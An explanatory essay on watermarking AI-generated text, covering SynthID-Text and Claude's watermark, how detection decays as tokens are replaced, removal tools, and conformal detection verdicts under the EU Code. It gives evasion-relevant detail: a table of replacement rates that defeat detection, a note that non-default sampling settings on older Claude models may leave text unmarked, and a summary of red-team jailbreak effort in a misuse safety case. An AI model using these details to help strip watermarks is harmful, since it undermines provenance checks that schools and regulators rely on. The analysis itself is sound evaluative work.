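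Google has also released the method as open-source software. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* says that it works with any language model and includes an example of how to train a detector. Releasing the method follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but it also lets attackers practise on text they have watermarked themselves, as Diaa and colleagues' attacker did.

The open-source version can have high error rates. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, the research-toolkit detector that missed most marked texts also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones. At that rate, a school that checked 1,000 honest essays would accuse about 54 students. Google and Anthropic may use different settings and longer texts, so we can't infer how well their own detectors perform from these numbers.

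### What Anthropic promises about Claude's text

Anthropic announced its version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit its use to Europe. Anthropic says that a detected mark means Claude was probably involved at some point, but that the mark cannot be used to tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

Anthropic expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A model from Delbianco and colleagues helps show what happens between these extremes. They assume that someone who doesn't know the key replaces each token at random with probability δ. Each token's bit depends on that token and the h tokens before it, so the bit survives only if none of those h + 1 tokens has changed. The average signal is therefore multiplied by (1 − δ)^(h+1).

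SynthID-Text generally uses the four preceding tokens, so h is 4. The table is for a text just long enough that, before editing, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches it 95% of the time. It assumes scores follow a normal distribution whose spread does not change.

| Tokens replaced | Signal left | Chance of detection | Length needed to restore 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | The original length |
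| 5% | 77% | 77% | 1.7 times as long |
| 10% | 59% | 51% | 2.9 times as long |
| 25% | 24% | 8% | 18 times as long |
| 50% | 3% | 1% | About 1,000 times as long |

On these assumptions, replacing one word in ten leaves a short text with about an even chance of being detected, while a much longer text would still be detected easily. Anthropic's statement about light editing may therefore be correct for a long report but wrong for a 300-word answer. The company says detection works less well on short samples, but neither its announcement nor its help page gives a minimum length or an error rate.

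Anthropic has said only that its watermark uses "a few words" of context, so the numbers for that watermark could differ. If h were 1, replacing 10% of the tokens would leave the chance of detection at about 81%. Clustered edits would also do less damage than scattered ones.

The required length grows so fast because the detector cannot identify which tokens still carry the signal and has to average over all of them. Delbianco and colleagues point out that counting the surviving tokens overestimates how much replacement a text can withstand. For a text four times as long as detection requires, that method gives a limit of 24% of tokens randomly replaced, but the correct limit is 13%.

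### Changes since August

In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer a detection service through an API. By early December, according to Anthropic's help page, text detection was in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, researchers, educational organisations and some other groups can apply, as can selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. Anyone can use the free checker for signed metadata in files.

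For now, an ordinary attacker cannot use the text detector to test edits. A student whose school has used it to accuse them also lacks access. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Robustness results measured against attackers without a detector will then no longer show how well the watermark resists the attackers it faces, even if the watermark has not changed.

The help page also describes a way to get unmarked text without editing anything. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface can adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how readily the model chooses less likely words. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, output may not reliably carry the watermark if these settings differ from the defaults. The newest models do not have this caveat. Changing the settings falls outside the robustness game because there may be no mark to remove,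 but that makes no difference to someone who wants unmarked text from Claude.

Removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's first announcement. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) describes new websites and a GitHub project with more than 4,500 stars. Many of the tools strip metadata or hidden characters, which leaves Claude's watermark in place because it uses no hidden characters. Guillaume Meyer, who developed one of the tools, admitted that the rewriting needed to remove the watermark did not work yet. Nobody could check the sellers' claims, because Anthropic had not released a detector. The claims were also as incomplete as the promises about robustness, since a claim that a tool "removes watermarks" needs to specify the success rate, the kind of text and the detector used to test it.

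### Verdicts with stated error rates

Delbianco and colleagues propose that providers issue a certificate stating how well their watermark survives specified changes, and that detectors return a verdict of "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The verdicts come from conformal prediction, which compares a new text with texts whose status the provider already knows.

Suppose a provider has scored 999 unmarked texts, and a new text scores higher than all but four of them. The new text is then in the top 5 of 1,000, or 0.5%. If the provider allows 1% false attributions, it can rule out "unmarked". It then compares the text with known marked texts, using a separate limit on how often it wrongly rules out "marked". If it can rule out only "unmarked", the verdict is that the evidence supports a watermark. If it can rule out both or neither, the verdict is inconclusive.

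This procedure would suit the Code, which notes that text detectors can give misleading or low-confidence results. Delbianco and colleagues found in a simulation that texts of around 200 tokens could be too short to give a firm result after ordinary editing. A provider may therefore have to mark a text that its detector cannot confidently classify.

The error limits hold only if the new text comes from the same kind of source as the known texts, and an attacker can deliberately break this condition. A heavily paraphrased text is unlike the marked texts in the provider's collection, so the limit on false exclusions does not apply to it. A forgery designed to score highly is unlike ordinary unmarked text, so the limit on false attributions does not protect against it.

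The Code requires detectors to offer a signed copy of each result, with a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the text. This would help someone prove in court which text the detector had checked, but it would not make the verdict more accurate.

### The promises in six fields

The table compares the Code's commitments for plain text, Anthropic's public description, and the editing model by Delbianco and colleagues. "Blank" means the claim does not specify that field.

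| Field | EU Code, plain text | Claude's text watermark | Delbianco and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Removal, copying, regeneration or modification, as the provider chooses | Removal | Removal |
| Knowledge | Blank | Blank | No key |
| Access | Blank, although providers may restrict text detectors to experts | Blank, although text detection is in private preview | Irrelevant, because the edits are random |
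| Resources | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Permitted changes | Word swaps, character edits, paraphrasing and translation cycles of unstated strength | "Light editing", with no stated limit | Random substitutions at a stated rate |
| Error rate or baseline | Measured by the provider, with no required level | Blank | Stated limits on false alarms and misses |

The most complete claim covers an attacker who replaces words at random. This is the least realistic attacker, since nobody edits an essay that way, but the claim is still useful as a minimum standard. A provider could publish detection rates for random replacement of 5%, 10% and 25% of the tokens at several text lengths, and outsiders with access to the detector could check them. The provider could then add results for a named paraphrasing program and for an attacker with a fixed number of detector queries.

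All three claims leave the resources field blank. Safety cases for misuse safeguards offer one way to fill it. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who asks a red team to get past an AI assistant's safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. The developer then uses the estimate to model how much the extra effort would deter people from misusing the assistant.

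For example, suppose that 1,000 people a year would try to use an assistant for some harmful project, and that 1% of them, or ten people, would succeed if the assistant helped them freely. If getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours and nine in ten would give up first, the expected number of successes falls to about one, assuming that those who persist are no more capable than the rest. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works in an hour, the number rises back towards ten. The developer in the paper therefore keeps monitoring the risk after release and responds when it rises.

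The attacker in this argument is a population with limited time and patience. The safeguard can fail against a determined expert, and so lose a security game in which any break counts as a defeat, but still reduce the total harm. The result depends on how many people would try and how soon they would give up, neither of which a developer can measure by red-teaming. A provider could make a similar argument about watermarks by estimating how many students would spend an hour removing one, but the Code does not call for such an estimate.
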